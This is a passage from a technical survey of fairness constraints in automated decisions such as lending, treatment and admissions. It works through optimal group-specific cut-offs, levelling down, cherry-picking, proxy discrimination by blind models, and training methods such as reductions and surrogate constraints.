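Maximin can be extreme, because even a tiny gain for the worse-off group outweighs any gain for the other. A prioritarian score avoids this, but somebody has to choose k. A minimum threshold is easier to explain to the public, but it counts a group just short of t as no better off than one far below it, and it doesn't measure inequality above t. When Hertweck and colleagues applied maximin to German credit records, the gap between men and women did not shrink steadily as the worse-off group's score rose. Most of the rules on their Pareto frontier would also have lost the bank money, so a lender has to weigh such a score against profit, as it would a gap between groups.

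The patterns can also be combined. Baumann and colleagues suggest requiring equality and a floor for each group, set at what the group would have had without a fairness requirement. This keeps the egalitarian aim and rules out levelling down, but the bank could meet the requirement only by making 60 more loans in group B, and would lose 63 units.

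## Finding the best decision rule within a tolerance

After writing its constraint, a decision maker still has to work out whom to approve. The bank in the earlier examples had only two possible scores, but most real scores can take many values. The best rule then usually gives each group its own cut-off, and the tolerance determines how far apart the cut-offs are.

### The price of equality

Suppose a second lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Scores run evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. The lender earns half a unit from a repaid loan and loses half a unit on a default, so a loan to someone with score p is worth, on average,

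0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5.

Without a constraint, the lender lends to everyone above 0.5, which is 62.5% of group A and 37.5% of group B, a gap of 25 percentage points. The expected profit is 212.5 units, or 0.10625 per applicant.

Now suppose the gap may be at most ε points. The standard method, which goes back to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, replaces the limit with a charge of λ units for every point of the gap, like the penalty described earlier. If λ is set so that the gap comes out at exactly ε, the resulting rule is also the best one under the original limit, because a more profitable rule with no larger a gap would have won under the charge as well. The calculation has four steps:

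1. A loan to someone in group A raises that group's approval rate by 0.1 points, which widens the gap and adds 0.1λ to the charge. It is worth making only if p − 0.5 − 0.1λ is above zero, so the cut-off for group A is 0.5 + 0.1λ.
2. A loan to someone in group B narrows the gap by 0.1 points and saves 0.1λ, so the cut-off for group B is 0.5 − 0.1λ.
3. Each group has 1,000 people spread over a range of 0.8, so moving its cut-off by 0.1λ changes the decision for 125λ of them, or 12.5λ points. Both groups' rates move, which leaves a gap of 25 − 25λ.
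4. Setting this equal to ε gives λ = 1 − ε/25.

For a tolerance of 10 points, λ is 0.6 and the cut-offs are 0.56 and 0.44. For full parity, λ is 1 and the cut-offs are 0.6 and 0.4.

The number λ is how many units the lender loses by closing the gap by one more point. At a gap of 10 points, the lender can close another point by refusing five people in group A who score about 0.56 and approving five in group B who score about 0.44. Each of these ten changes loses 0.06 units, for a total of 0.6.

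| Rule | Cut-offs (A, B) | Approval rates (A, B) | Gap | Profit per applicant | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 0.50, 0.50 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 25 points | 0.1063 | none |
| Half the gap | 0.55, 0.45 | 56.3%, 43.8% | 12.5 points | 0.1047 | 1.5% |
| Minimum ratio of 0.8 | 0.549, 0.439 | 56.4%, 45.1% | 11.3 points | 0.1043 | 1.8% |
| Tolerance of 10 points | 0.56, 0.44 | 55%, 45% | 10 points | 0.1040 | 2.1% |
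| Full parity | 0.60, 0.40 | 50%, 50% | none | 0.1000 | 5.9% |

The lender loses a quarter as much by halving the gap as by closing it. The first changes affect people who score almost exactly 0.5, and the lender barely cares whether it lends to them, so it loses only 0.02 units by closing the first point. Later changes affect people further from 0.5, so the loss per point rises steadily, reaching 0.98 units for the last one. The total loss from closing g points is g²/50 units, which is 12.5 for the whole gap and about 3.1 for half of it.

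The exact quarter depends on the scores being evenly spread, but the general pattern does not. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that for statistical parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, the loss of accuracy is a convex function of the gap. Each further point cut from the gap therefore reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Even the first point can still reduce accuracy a lot if hardly anyone scores near the original cut-off, because the lender then has to refuse or approve people further away from it. The bank with two scores was an extreme case, since every point reduced its accuracy by the same amount.

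The price λ also explains why the lender uses its whole tolerance. At any gap below 25 points, λ is above zero, so the lender would earn more if the gap were a little wider. It therefore widens the gap to the limit, leaving group B exactly ε behind. This regularity makes a fully used tolerance hard to justify to group B. In the general solution by Zeng and colleagues, the best rule likewise shifts the cut-offs only as far as needed to bring the gap within the tolerance.

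### Who moves and by how much

When the difference is limited to ε = 10 points, the lender approves 75 fewer people in group A and 75 more in group B. Group B now has people just below the cut-off as well as far below it, so the lender doesn't just level down as the first bank did.

With a minimum ratio of γ = 0.8, one more approval in group B counts in full towards meeting the requirement, while one fewer in group A counts only 0.8 as much. The lender therefore moves group B's cut-off further, approving 61 fewer people in group A and 76 more in group B. Compared with a maximum difference that is about equally strict, a minimum ratio relies somewhat more on approving people and less on refusing them.

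Group size matters more. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) gives a formula for the most accurate rule, in which each group's cut-off moves away from 1/2 in inverse proportion to the group's share of the population. If group B makes up a tenth of the applicants, its cut-off moves nine times as far as group A's. Full parity then needs cut-offs of 0.52 for group A and 0.32 for group B, and both groups have an approval rate of 60%. Group A's cut-off barely changes, but in group B the lender approves some applicants with only about a one-in-three chance of repaying, which may not benefit them if default is harmful.

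Under equal opportunity, the charge for a loan now depends on the applicant's score. Someone with a score of 0.8 is twice as likely to repay as someone with a score of 0.4, so approving them has twice the effect on the true positive rate. The single cut-off gives true positive rates of 78% and 61%. Cut-offs of about 0.56 and 0.43 equalise them at 71% and cost 2.6% of profit, less than half the cost of full parity.

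### Why the best rule is a cut-off

The calculation above assumed that the lender compares each applicant's score with a cutoff. To be sure that no other kind of rule would do better, we have to consider every possible rule, including lotteries and rules that select applicants from the middle of the score range.

Under statistical parity, a lender that approves a given share of a group earns most by approving the people with the highest scores. For equal false positive rates, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* uses an exchange argument. Suppose a court detains someone with a 20% risk of reoffending and releases two people from the same group who each have a 60% risk. Detaining the first person adds 0.8 to the expected number of people detained needlessly, and detaining the other two would add 0.4 each. The court can therefore release the first and detain the other two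 without changing its false positive rate, while the expected number of reoffenders it detains rises from 0.2 to 1.2. Such an exchange is possible whenever a rule doesn't apply a cut-off within each group, so the best rule must apply one.

Hardt and colleagues found the best rules for two criteria, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Equal opportunity needs one fixed cut-off per group, while equalized odds usually needs some random decisions, because the lender must match two error rates at once and may predict repayment better in one group than in the other. In the better-predicted group, the lender refuses everyone below a lower cut-off, approves everyone above a higher one, and decides at random in between, which makes its decisions as inaccurate as in the other group. This is levelling down, but Hardt and colleagues see a useful incentive in it, because the lender loses money by predicting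 poorly for one group and can recover it by improving those predictions.

One half of sufficiency requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in each group. Under the second lender's single cut-off, these shares are 75% in group A and 65% in group B. The most profitable way to equalise them is to lower group A's cut-off to 0.4 and raise group B's to 0.6. Both shares are then 70%, but the gap in approval rates doubles to 50 percentage points. Enforcing parity would move each cut-off in the opposite direction.

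Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proved that group-specific cut-offs are optimal for each half of sufficiency on its own, though in some populations the best rule for one group approves the people below its cut-off instead of those above it. Meeting both halves together takes a more complicated rule. In every group but one, it approves some people while refusing others in the same group with higher scores.

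### From full fairness to every degree of it

Most of these theorems concern exact equality, but several authors extended them to tolerances early on. The exchange for false positive rates leaves each group's rate unchanged, so it also works when the rates may differ by up to ε, as *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* noted. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, proved that group cut-offs are also optimal under a maximum difference or a minimum ratio in approval rates. They also gave a simple procedure that starts from the unconstrained decisions, ranks the possible changes by how much of the gap each closes per unit of accuracy lost, and makes them in that order until the constraint holds. Zeng and colleagues then derived explicit formulas for any tolerance, and *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional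 classification* (2025) extended the approach to data consisting of whole curves, such as a measurement taken continuously over time.

The earlier optimality theorems cover more than full parity, contrary to what Wilms and Heitz suggest. Their own theorem is new because it covers any fairness score based on each group's average benefit, including maximin, prioritarian and minimum-threshold scores, and lets the benefit of a decision depend on the outcome, as a loan's does if default harms the borrower. For every such score, each rule on the Pareto frontier uses one cut-off per group and, within each group, approves either everyone above it or everyone below it. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule does at least as well on both utility and fairness and better on one of them.

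The proof is again an exchange. Given any rule, we can sort one group's members into narrow bands by score and change the share of people approved in two bands at once, in proportions that keep the group's average benefit the same. If every approval counts as the same benefit, this means swapping people. Approving someone with a score of 0.7 in place of someone with 0.6 keeps the approval rate the same and earns the lender another 0.1 units. Wilms and Heitz work through all the cases and show that some such change raises the decision maker's utility unless the group already has a cut-off rule. Any fairness score calculated from the groups' average benefits stays the same, so the new rule is as fair as the old one by that score and more useful to the decision maker. The old rule was therefore not on the frontier.

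This gives a simple way to draw the frontier, which is to choose a grid of possible cut-offs for each group, try every combination in both directions, and discard each rule that another one beats. With two groups and 1,000 cut-offs in each, there are 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million rules, which a computer can check easily. The calculation needs only the distribution of scores in each group, not a model that can score individuals, so an outsider with a good estimate of these distributions could see how far a lender's existing system falls short of the frontier. A third group would raise the number of rules to 8 billion, which would require a coarser grid or a more efficient search.

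The theorem handles only one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't cover equalized odds or full sufficiency, which each require two equalities, though Zeng and colleagues solve equalized odds for any tolerance. The theorem also assumes that everyone in a group with the same outcome gains or loses the same amount from the same decision, and that the scores are as accurate as the available information allows. If many people share a score, the cut-off may fall at that score, and the decision maker again needs a lottery to approve only some of them. The most important limitation is that the theorem lets the decision maker use a separate rule for each group.

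### When the best rule prefers lower scores

Wilms and Heitz give an example in which the optimal rule approves people below a cut-off. A hospital decides whom to treat for a disease. It gains 1 unit by treating someone who has the disease and loses 0.5 by treating someone who doesn't, so if it considered only its own gain, it would treat everyone whose probability of illness is above 1/3. Patients gain 1 unit from treatment if they are ill and lose 1 from its side effects if they are not, so treatment helps them on average only if that probability is above 1/2. The average probability of illness is 0.45 in one group and 0.625 in the other. The hospital wants the two groups to benefit equally on average.

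It can narrow the gap in average benefit to 0.18 with ordinary rules, by treating everyone in the second group and everyone above 0.42 in the first. After that, the first group has little more to gain. Even a cut-off of 0.5, which suits its patients best, would give them an average benefit of only about 0.08, compared with 0.25 in the second group. To narrow the gap much further, the hospital has to make the second group worse off, and it looks for the cheapest way:

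- Refusing someone with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.8 units of benefit from the group and costs the hospital 0.85, or about 1.1 per unit.
- Refusing someone with a probability of 0.6 takes away only 0.2 units and costs the hospital 0.4, or 2 per unit.
- Treating someone with a probability of 0.2 lowers the group's benefit by 0.6 and costs the hospital just 0.2.

The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the people most likely to be ill and treats those least likely to need it. With these numbers, full equality means treating everybody in the second group below about 0.73 and refusing the rest, who are more than a quarter of the group. This hardly helps the first group, so it is levelling down by treating the wrong people in the second.

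This can happen only when the positive decision helps some people and harms others, or when the criterion itself compares people who received the same decision, as sufficiency does. Under statistical parity or equal opportunity, every approval counts as a benefit, and the best rule always approves the highest scorers. Lenders who start counting the harm of default lose this guarantee. A measure that describes borrowers' interests more accurately can produce a worse rule if lenders still aim to equalise it.

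### Cherry-picking

Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, call this kind of selection cherry-picking. A model cherry-picks if it approves one person and refuses another from the same group who is more likely to succeed. They imagine a university whose admissions model is stricter with women than with men, so that a larger share of the women it admits graduate. The law requires these shares to be similar. Suppose 90 of the 100 women admitted will graduate, compared with 75% of the men. The university could lower its cut-off for women. If the additional women each have a 60% chance of graduating, it must admit another 100 to bring the share down to 75%, and 60 of them will graduate. But if the staff are overworked and want as few extra students as possible, they can also reach 75% by admitting 20 women who are certain to drop out.

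Favier and Calders prove that honest optimisation can lead to cherry-picking, which people usually describe as a trick that a malicious decision maker might use to pass a fairness test. They conclude that fairness is not an optimisation problem. Their proof uses results from the mathematics of cake-cutting, which studies how to divide something among people who value its parts differently, and treats each possible decision as a player who wants a share of the population. For a wide range of fairness constraints, the best rule may have to cherry-pick. Someone who asks software for the most accurate model with a small gap might get such a rule without noticing. The rule could also reinforce prejudice, since the people it selects from a disadvantaged group will tend to do badly.

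Adding another constraint still leaves an optimisation problem, but its solution isn't attractive either. The hospital could demand equal benefit and also forbid any rule that passes over a patient for one in the same group with a lower probability of illness. It would then have to raise its cut-off until it treated only about a tenth of the second group, to bring their average benefit down to the first group's. Nobody would receive a treatment that was likely to harm them, but many people who needed it would go without.

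The problem in this example is the aim of equal benefit, which the hospital can reach only by hurting one group. If it aimed instead to do as well as possible for the worse-off group, it would have no reason to refuse the sickest patients in the other. Favier and Calders are right that a small gap doesn't make a rule fair, and that no one should accept a rule just because it is optimal. But their result isn't an argument against optimisation itself. Optimisation finds the rule that meets a target with the least sacrifice. If that rule is appalling, that is good evidence that the target left out something important, and it is better to discover this before the rule is used on patients.

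### Different cut-offs for different groups

Even without cherry-picking, the optimal rules treat people differently because of their group. At a tolerance of 10 points, the second lender refuses someone in group A with a score of 0.55 and approves someone in group B with a score of 0.45. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* presents this as a conflict between two ideas of equality: holding everyone to the same cut-off, whatever their race, and achieving parity between groups. Parity nearly always requires different cut-offs, even when the groups have the same base rate, because their scores may still be spread differently around the average.

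American employment law contains a similar conflict. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, which includes basing a decision explicitly on race or sex. It also restricts disparate impact, meaning neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group without adequate justification. An employer that sets different cut-offs for men and women to reduce disparate impact risks committing disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues describe the legality of such cut-offs as debated, and they could be illegal under Nachbar's reading of the law, discussed earlier.

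A single cut-off is only as fair as the scores it is applied to, which weakens the moral case for it. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* describes a court that wants to release all white defendants. Suppose that 20% of defendants in each group would reoffend, and that the court detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. It uses prior arrests and other information to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores this information for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. The court then detains only Black defendants, even though the cut-off is the same for everyone and the scores are calibrated, since one in five people with a score of 20% reoffends in either group.

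Separate cut-offs also have practical advantages. Lipton and colleagues point out that they keep the order within each group, so nobody loses a place to a less promising candidate from the same group. A decision maker can add the constraint that no one in the disadvantaged group loses an approval they would otherwise have had, and the best rule will still be a cut-off for each group. The cut-offs are also easy to understand, so an official who sees 0.56 and 0.44 can argue about whether a difference of 0.12 is justified. Favier and Calders have doubts about optimisation, but they accept different standards for different groups because scores may reflect past bias, which the lower cut-off makes up for.

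The applicant in group A with a score of 0.55 still has a complaint. Whether that person has been wronged depends on why group B scores lower. If the lender's data understate how reliably people in group B repay, a score of 0.45 may correspond to a true repayment probability of 0.55, and the two cut-offs then apply the same standard. If the scores are accurate, the lender is denying one person a loan for the sake of equality between groups, and needs to justify that.

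### Models that imitate separate cut-offs

Many developers try to avoid the problem by using group membership to check the gap during training, but not as an input to the finished model. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes. The methods appeal to employers partly because they resemble designing a fair test in advance, which the US Supreme Court treated more favourably in *Ricci v. DeStefano* than changing the results afterwards.

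Such a model can narrow the gap only by using other features that indicate people's group. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants whose chances of being hired had depended only on their work experience. Women had less experience on average, and longer hair. They then trained a model to equalise men's and women's hiring rates without using sex as an input, and it nearly did so by favouring long hair. The model rejected several women with more than 12 years' experience because they had short hair, and hired some men with little experience because they had long hair.

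They saw the same thing in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Since the university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, they created a bias by marking a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The constrained model then moved 43 applicants from admission to rejection, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. According to Fazelpour and Lipton, the model relied partly on applicants' fields of interest, favouring fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over fields with more men, such as machine learning. A woman who wanted to work in machine learning was worse off because other women had chosen differently, and the policy would discourage the women who might have made that field less male.

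Separate cut-offs would have been more accurate as well. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a blind model and the best pair of cut-offs approve the same share of each group, the blind model can't be more accurate, and is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions. On the admissions data, the ratio of women's to men's admission rates was 71.4% without any constraint. The blind method raised it to at most 77.6%, while separate cut-offs achieved 78.3% with the same accuracy and could reach any ratio by giving up some more accuracy.

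Wilms and Heitz found that a blind model, which has no access to group membership, can come close to reproducing separate cut-offs for each group. They used a method by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente, which searches for good combinations of accuracy and a small gap in positive decisions between groups, to train blind models on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They also trained an ordinary model on the same features and tried 100 × 100 pairs of cut-offs on its scores. They then sorted people into 25 bands by score and calculated the share of each group that received a positive decision in each band.

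When the only aim was accuracy, both methods used a cut-off near 0.5 for both groups. When the gap had to shrink to five points, both lowered the cut-off for one group and raised it for the other, but the blind model's share of positive decisions rose gradually over a range of scores instead of jumping at a single score. The explicit cut-offs were more accurate at every gap. Their use of group membership was not the only reason, since they were also more accurate when both groups had the same cut-off. Part of the blind model's disadvantage came from its training method.

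This is one comparison on one dataset, and Wilms and Heitz call it anecdotal, but their theorem gives a reason to expect the same elsewhere. If the best rules all use separate cut-offs, any method that searches thoroughly enough for a good rule will move towards them, as far as the other features allow. A blind model comes closest to them when those features reveal group membership almost perfectly. When they reveal it only roughly, the model treats people according to how typical of their group they seem, as it did with the short-haired women.

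The two approaches are therefore hard to separate legally. If separate cut-offs count as direct discrimination, Wilms and Heitz ask whether a blind model that behaves in nearly the same way should count too. Lipton and colleagues think a blind model should be no less suspect than one that uses the group openly when other features fully reveal someone's group. A court that allowed the blind model and banned the open one would reward employers for collecting features that reveal sex or race, even if those features had nothing to do with the job. If it banned both, employers would have few ways to narrow a gap deliberately other than finding better information about the people they assess.

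## Training a model under a relaxed constraint

The second lender could find its cut-offs with a short calculation because it already had accurate scores and knew each applicant's group. Many developers still have to train a model on records of past applicants, and the law may forbid them to use group membership when the model makes decisions. They therefore have to build the tolerance into the training.

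### Why a count is hard to train on

Suppose a model gives each applicant x a number f(x) and approves the applicant if f(x) is above zero. A typical training program starts with rough weights for income, credit history and other features. It calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the result, adjusts the weights to improve the result, and repeats this many times.

An approval rate can't guide such a program, because it changes only when an applicant's score crosses zero. Suppose the refused applicant closest to approval in group B has a score of −0.02. A small adjustment that raises the score to −0.01 leaves group B's approval rate unchanged, so the rate gives no indication that the adjustment was a step in the right direction. A slightly larger adjustment raises the score above zero, and in a group of 200 people the rate jumps by half a percentage point.

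A further difficulty, described in *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015), is that a minimum impact ratio is not a convex constraint. If a constraint is convex, any blend of two models that satisfy it also satisfies it, and a program that keeps improving an ordinary linear model will reach the best one. Without convexity, the program can get stuck at a poor model because no nearby model is better.

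Developers avoid these difficulties by having a separate program do the counting, replacing the count with a smoother function, or changing the data before training.

### The reductions approach

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training runs. Their method needs past records that include each person's group, a training program that accepts a different cost for each mistake, and a limit ε. For statistical parity the constraints are

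|P(D = 1 | a) − P(D = 1)| ≤ ε for every group a,

so each group's approval rate may differ from the overall rate by at most ε.

The method is a game between two programs. The learner chooses a model to keep both errors and penalties low, and the other program sets the penalties for violating the constraints.

1. The price-setter puts the same price on every constraint.
2. The learner converts the prices into a cost for approving and a cost for refusing each person in the records, and trains the model with the lowest total cost.
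3. The price-setter counts the new model's approvals. It raises the price of each constraint that the model breaks and lowers the others, keeping the sum of the prices below a ceiling B.
4. They repeat the last two steps until neither could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from its average choice so far. The finished rule is a mixture of all the models the learner has trained.

To illustrate the second step, suppose the groups are equally large, group A's approval rate is too high, and the penalty is 0.1 for approving too many people in group A and 0.1 for approving too few in group B. The formula then adds 0.2 to the loss from approving anyone in group A and subtracts 0.2 in group B. If a mistake has a loss of 1, approving someone in group A with score p has an expected loss of 1 − p + 0.2, and refusing them has an expected loss of p. Approval has the lower expected loss when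 p is above 0.6 in group A and above 0.4 in group B, which are the cut-offs that gave the second lender full parity. A model without access to group membership has to respond to these adjustments through other features, as the blind hiring model did with hair length.

The learner trains on the same records with new weights, so it never has to handle the jumps in approval rates. Someone who repaid counts as 1.2 people in group B and 0.8 in group A, and these weights are swapped for someone who defaulted. Only the part of the algorithm that sets the penalty for violating the constraint uses approval rates, and it computes them by counting approvals.

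If the learner always finds the model with the lowest weighted error, then, apart from errors caused by limited data, the finished rule's error rate is at most 2ν above that of the best rule that satisfies the constraints, and the finished rule exceeds each limit by at most about 1/B. Bringing 1/B down to one percentage point requires a B of 100. With ν at 0.01 and two groups, the proven upper bound is then 2.6 billion training runs, which is impractical. In practice, when Agarwal and colleagues set ε to values between 0.001 and 0.1, the finished rules stayed close to the Pareto frontier on the training data. The guarantee also assumes an exact minimum, which common training programs only approximate because they replace the count of mistakes with a smooth measure.

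ε limits how far each group's approval rate can be from the overall rate, not the gap between groups, so it is easy to set wrongly. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets about methods for reducing bias, warns that the gap can be twice the chosen bound. With two equally large groups, ε = 0.10 allows approval rates of 60% and 40%. If group B makes up only a tenth of applicants, the overall rate is close to group A's, and the same ε allows a gap of about 11 points. Setting ε to 0.05 keeps the gap to at most 10 points whatever the group sizes.

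Agarwal and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for slack. The first, c, is the inequality that the decision maker is willing to accept. The second, ε, allows for the difference between the rates in a limited set of records and the true rates. The program uses only their sum, so someone who reads a single figure of 0.05 in the settings can't tell how much of it is an allowance for chance and how much is inequality the decision maker chose to accept.

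The finished rule picks one of its models at random for each applicant, so two people with identical applications can get different decisions. A developer who finds this unacceptable can instead train one model for each of a range of penalties for violating the constraint, and choose the best. For statistical parity with two groups, this means varying a single number. With four groups, it means varying three numbers for statistical parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding. Neither method can handle sufficiency, because sufficiency compares people who received the same decision, and the model determines who those people are.

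### Replacing the count with an average

Zafar and colleagues change the constraint so that an ordinary training program can handle it directly. Let z be 1 for people in group A and 0 for people in group B, and let z̄ be its average. Their surrogate limits the covariance between group membership and f:

|(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) f(xᵢ)| ≤ c

The covariance equals the difference between the two groups' average values of f, multiplied by a constant. The developer removes group membership from the features, chooses the covariance limit c, and uses standard software to find the model that fits the records best within that limit. For linear models, the main case studied, the constraint is convex, so no other model of the same kind has both a better fit and a smaller covariance.

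This guarantee doesn't extend to approval rates. Zafar and colleagues observed that the impact ratio rose as they reduced c, but they acknowledge that they could not derive this link. A covariance limit of 0.02 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular gap in approval rates, and a developer who wants a ratio of 0.8 has to try several values of c and count the approvals under each.

A developer can instead minimise the covariance while allowing the model to fit the records only slightly worse than the best model does. This suits American disparate impact law, which lets an employer keep a disparity only as far as business necessity requires. A stricter version also requires that nobody in a chosen set loses an approval. Zafar and colleagues compared the two versions on a bank's marketing records, where a positive decision was a prediction that a customer would open a deposit account.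 The ordinary version narrowed the gap only by taking positive predictions away from the better-off group. The stricter version gave more positive predictions to both groups, with some loss of accuracy. A developer can therefore rule out one form of levelling down during training.

Michele Donini and colleagues use nearly the same surrogate for equal opportunity, averaging f only over people who would repay. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) presents a general form of their framework, in which ε limits the difference between the groups' average losses. This limits the gap in actual decisions if the loss counts mistakes, but only the gap in the surrogate if the loss is linear, the version software can easily handle.

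### Why the surrogate can fail

The proof by Lohaus and colleagues that the linear surrogate ignores the position of the cut-off is short. Write f(x) = g(x) + b, where b is the intercept, a constant that the model adds to everybody's score. Raising b has the same effect as lowering the cut-off for everyone, so it can change approval rates completely. But the surrogate gap is

(mean of g in A + b) − (mean of g in B + b) = mean of g in A − mean of g in B,

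and b cancels. The same happens in the covariance formula, where b appears only in the term b × (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄). Deviations from an average always add up to zero, so this term is zero too.

Suppose four people in group A have scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in group B have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, so the disparity measured by the surrogate is zero for any intercept.

| Added to every score | Approved in A | Approved in B | Surrogate gap |
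|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 25% | 0 |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The surrogate can also be nonzero when approval rates are equal. Zafar and colleagues write that equal approval rates make the covariance approximately zero if the training set is large enough, but this is not true in general. Suppose half of group A scores 3 and half scores −1, while half of group B scores 1 and half scores −1. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, but their average scores are 1 and 0, so the covariance is not zero, regardless of the size of the training set.

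Lohaus and colleagues found both kinds of failure in real data. In one test, they predicted whether people in celebrity photographs were smiling, using descriptions of features such as hair colour and glasses. They compared the rates of positive predictions for men and women under three linear models, including one from their own method, SearchFair.

| Model | Surrogate gap | True gap | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
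| No constraint | 0.51 | 25 points | 16% |
| Linear surrogate | 0.02 | 21 points | 16% |
| SearchFair | 0.42 | 2 points | 19% |

The surrogate constraint removed nearly all of the surrogate gap but only 4 of the 25 points of the actual gap. The fairest of the three models would have violated the surrogate constraint by a wide margin.

The problem is often worse with flexible models. On 1,000 records from the Adult data, Lohaus and colleagues varied both the tolerance and a setting that controls how simple the model must be. For the most flexible models, the tolerance had no effect on the true gap. A flexible model can satisfy the surrogate by moving a few people's scores far from the cut-off, like the score of −3 in the small example. This shifts the group averages a lot but changes hardly any decisions. Tightening the tolerance helped only when the model had to be simple, so a developer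 could easily credit the fairness constraint with an improvement that came from the simplicity setting.

Two attempts to provide a guarantee didn't solve the problem. Donini and colleagues proved that the true gap stays close to the surrogate gap if another quantity is small, but a developer can check that quantity only after training, when it is just as easy to count the approvals. Yongkai Wu and colleagues bounded the true gap above and below with two smooth functions. When Lohaus and colleagues tried this on a simple invented dataset, no model could satisfy both bounds unless the permitted gap was more than 1.13. A limit that high allows any gap, because the largest possible gap is 1, which occurs when everyone in one group is approved and no one in the other is.

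### Searching for the right penalty

SearchFair still uses a surrogate, but only to guide training, and it evaluates the result by counting decisions. It needs group labels only during training.

1. Train a model without a fairness penalty, and count approvals to see which group is ahead.
2. Add a smooth penalty that pushes the model towards the other group, with a weight λ large enough to put that group ahead. In the experiments, λ = 1 was usually enough.
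3. Train a model with λ halfway between the two values and count again. Keep the half of the range in which the lead changes hands.
4. Repeat the third step. After the ten rounds that Lohaus and colleagues used, the range is about a thousandth of its original width.

The search works because the gap changes continuously with λ. If group A is ahead at one end of the range and group B at the other, the gap must be zero somewhere in between. Lohaus and colleagues prove this under several conditions:

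- The training problem is strongly convex, which means that it has a single best solution and curves upwards at a minimum rate in every direction. A standard penalty on large weights ensures this for linear models.
- The surrogate stays within fixed limits.
- The models form a space in which distances make sense, and a small change to a model changes each person's score only slightly.
- Practically nobody in either group scores exactly zero.
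- The distribution of people in each group is mathematically well behaved.

Ordinary linear models usually meet these conditions, but neural networks generally don't, because their training problem is not convex. The proof also concerns the whole population. In a finite set of records, the gap still jumps, so the search can only bring it close to zero.

SearchFair aims for full equality, but a developer can stop the search as soon as the gap is within ε. By the continuity result, every gap between the original one and zero occurs at some value of λ, so it may be better to search for the value at which the gap is exactly ε. The developer then gives up no more accuracy than the tolerance requires.

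In the experiments on six datasets, SearchFair was reliably among the fairest methods. Only a method by Andrew Cotter and colleagues, which, like the reductions approach, treats training as a game, matched it. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a fair model will be useful. On the Adult data, SearchFair's linear model achieved statistical parity by giving everyone the same prediction. It was wrong 24% of the time, compared with 19% for the unconstrained model. A developer who looked only at the fairness gap would count this model as a success.

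### Steeper curves and firm limits

*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the linear surrogate's failure to people far from the cut-off. Someone with a score of 100 affects the average a hundred times as much as someone with a score of 1, although each counts as one approval. The paper proposes a surrogate that stays between 0 and 1, such as the S-shaped curve σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). In the example with four people in each group, the true gap is 0.50. The linear surrogate gives zero, the S-shaped curve gives 0.12, and a curve ten times as steep gives 0.50.

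If the curve's value for every person is within δ of 0 or 1, and the surrogate gap is at most ε, then the true gap is at most about ε + δ. For example, with a δ of 1 percentage point and a tolerance ε of 10 points, the true gap is at most about 11 points. This guarantee covers only the training records, and it requires that nobody's score lies close to the cut-off.

A very steep curve is nearly flat everywhere except at the cut-off, so training could again have no slope to follow. Khatti and colleagues looked for this problem and didn't find it, and their steeper curves produced the impact ratios they had asked for. They used a small neural network on one dataset and a linear model on the other, so larger networks might behave differently.

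They also compared firm limits with penalties. On law-school records, a heavier penalty didn't always reduce the unfairness, and they had to try many penalties to reach a particular level. With a firm limit, they could state the ratio directly, but the resulting model could still be useless. When they required a ratio of 0.8 on two fairness measures at once in the Adult data, accuracy fell to 75.7%, compared with about 76% for the constant model in the experiments by Lohaus and colleagues.

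Researchers have since worked on solving such problems for larger models and datasets. *A Fletcher's Augmented Lagrangian-Based Stochastic First-Order Method for Nonconvex Equality-Constrained Optimization* (2026) and *Stochastic Augmented Lagrangian Framework with Second-Order Convergence Guarantees for Nonconvex Expectation-Constrained Optimization* (2026) present methods that estimate the constraint from a small random sample of the data at each step. Both papers test their methods on a requirement that a chosen group receive enough positive predictions. Both express this requirement with the ordinary S-shaped curve, so a program could solve the problem perfectly and still produce too few approvals, as happened to Khatti and colleagues before they used a steeper curve.

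Other recent work keeps the simpler surrogates. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) replaces a limit on the ratio of positive predictions in the COMPAS data with convex surrogates, because the limit is not convex. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) builds the constraint into a neural network, so that it holds whenever the network makes predictions. But the guarantee covers the groups' average predictions, and the paper explains that it does not extend to limits on approval rates. In the earlier example, two groups both averaged 0.7, but their approval rates were 50 percentage points apart.

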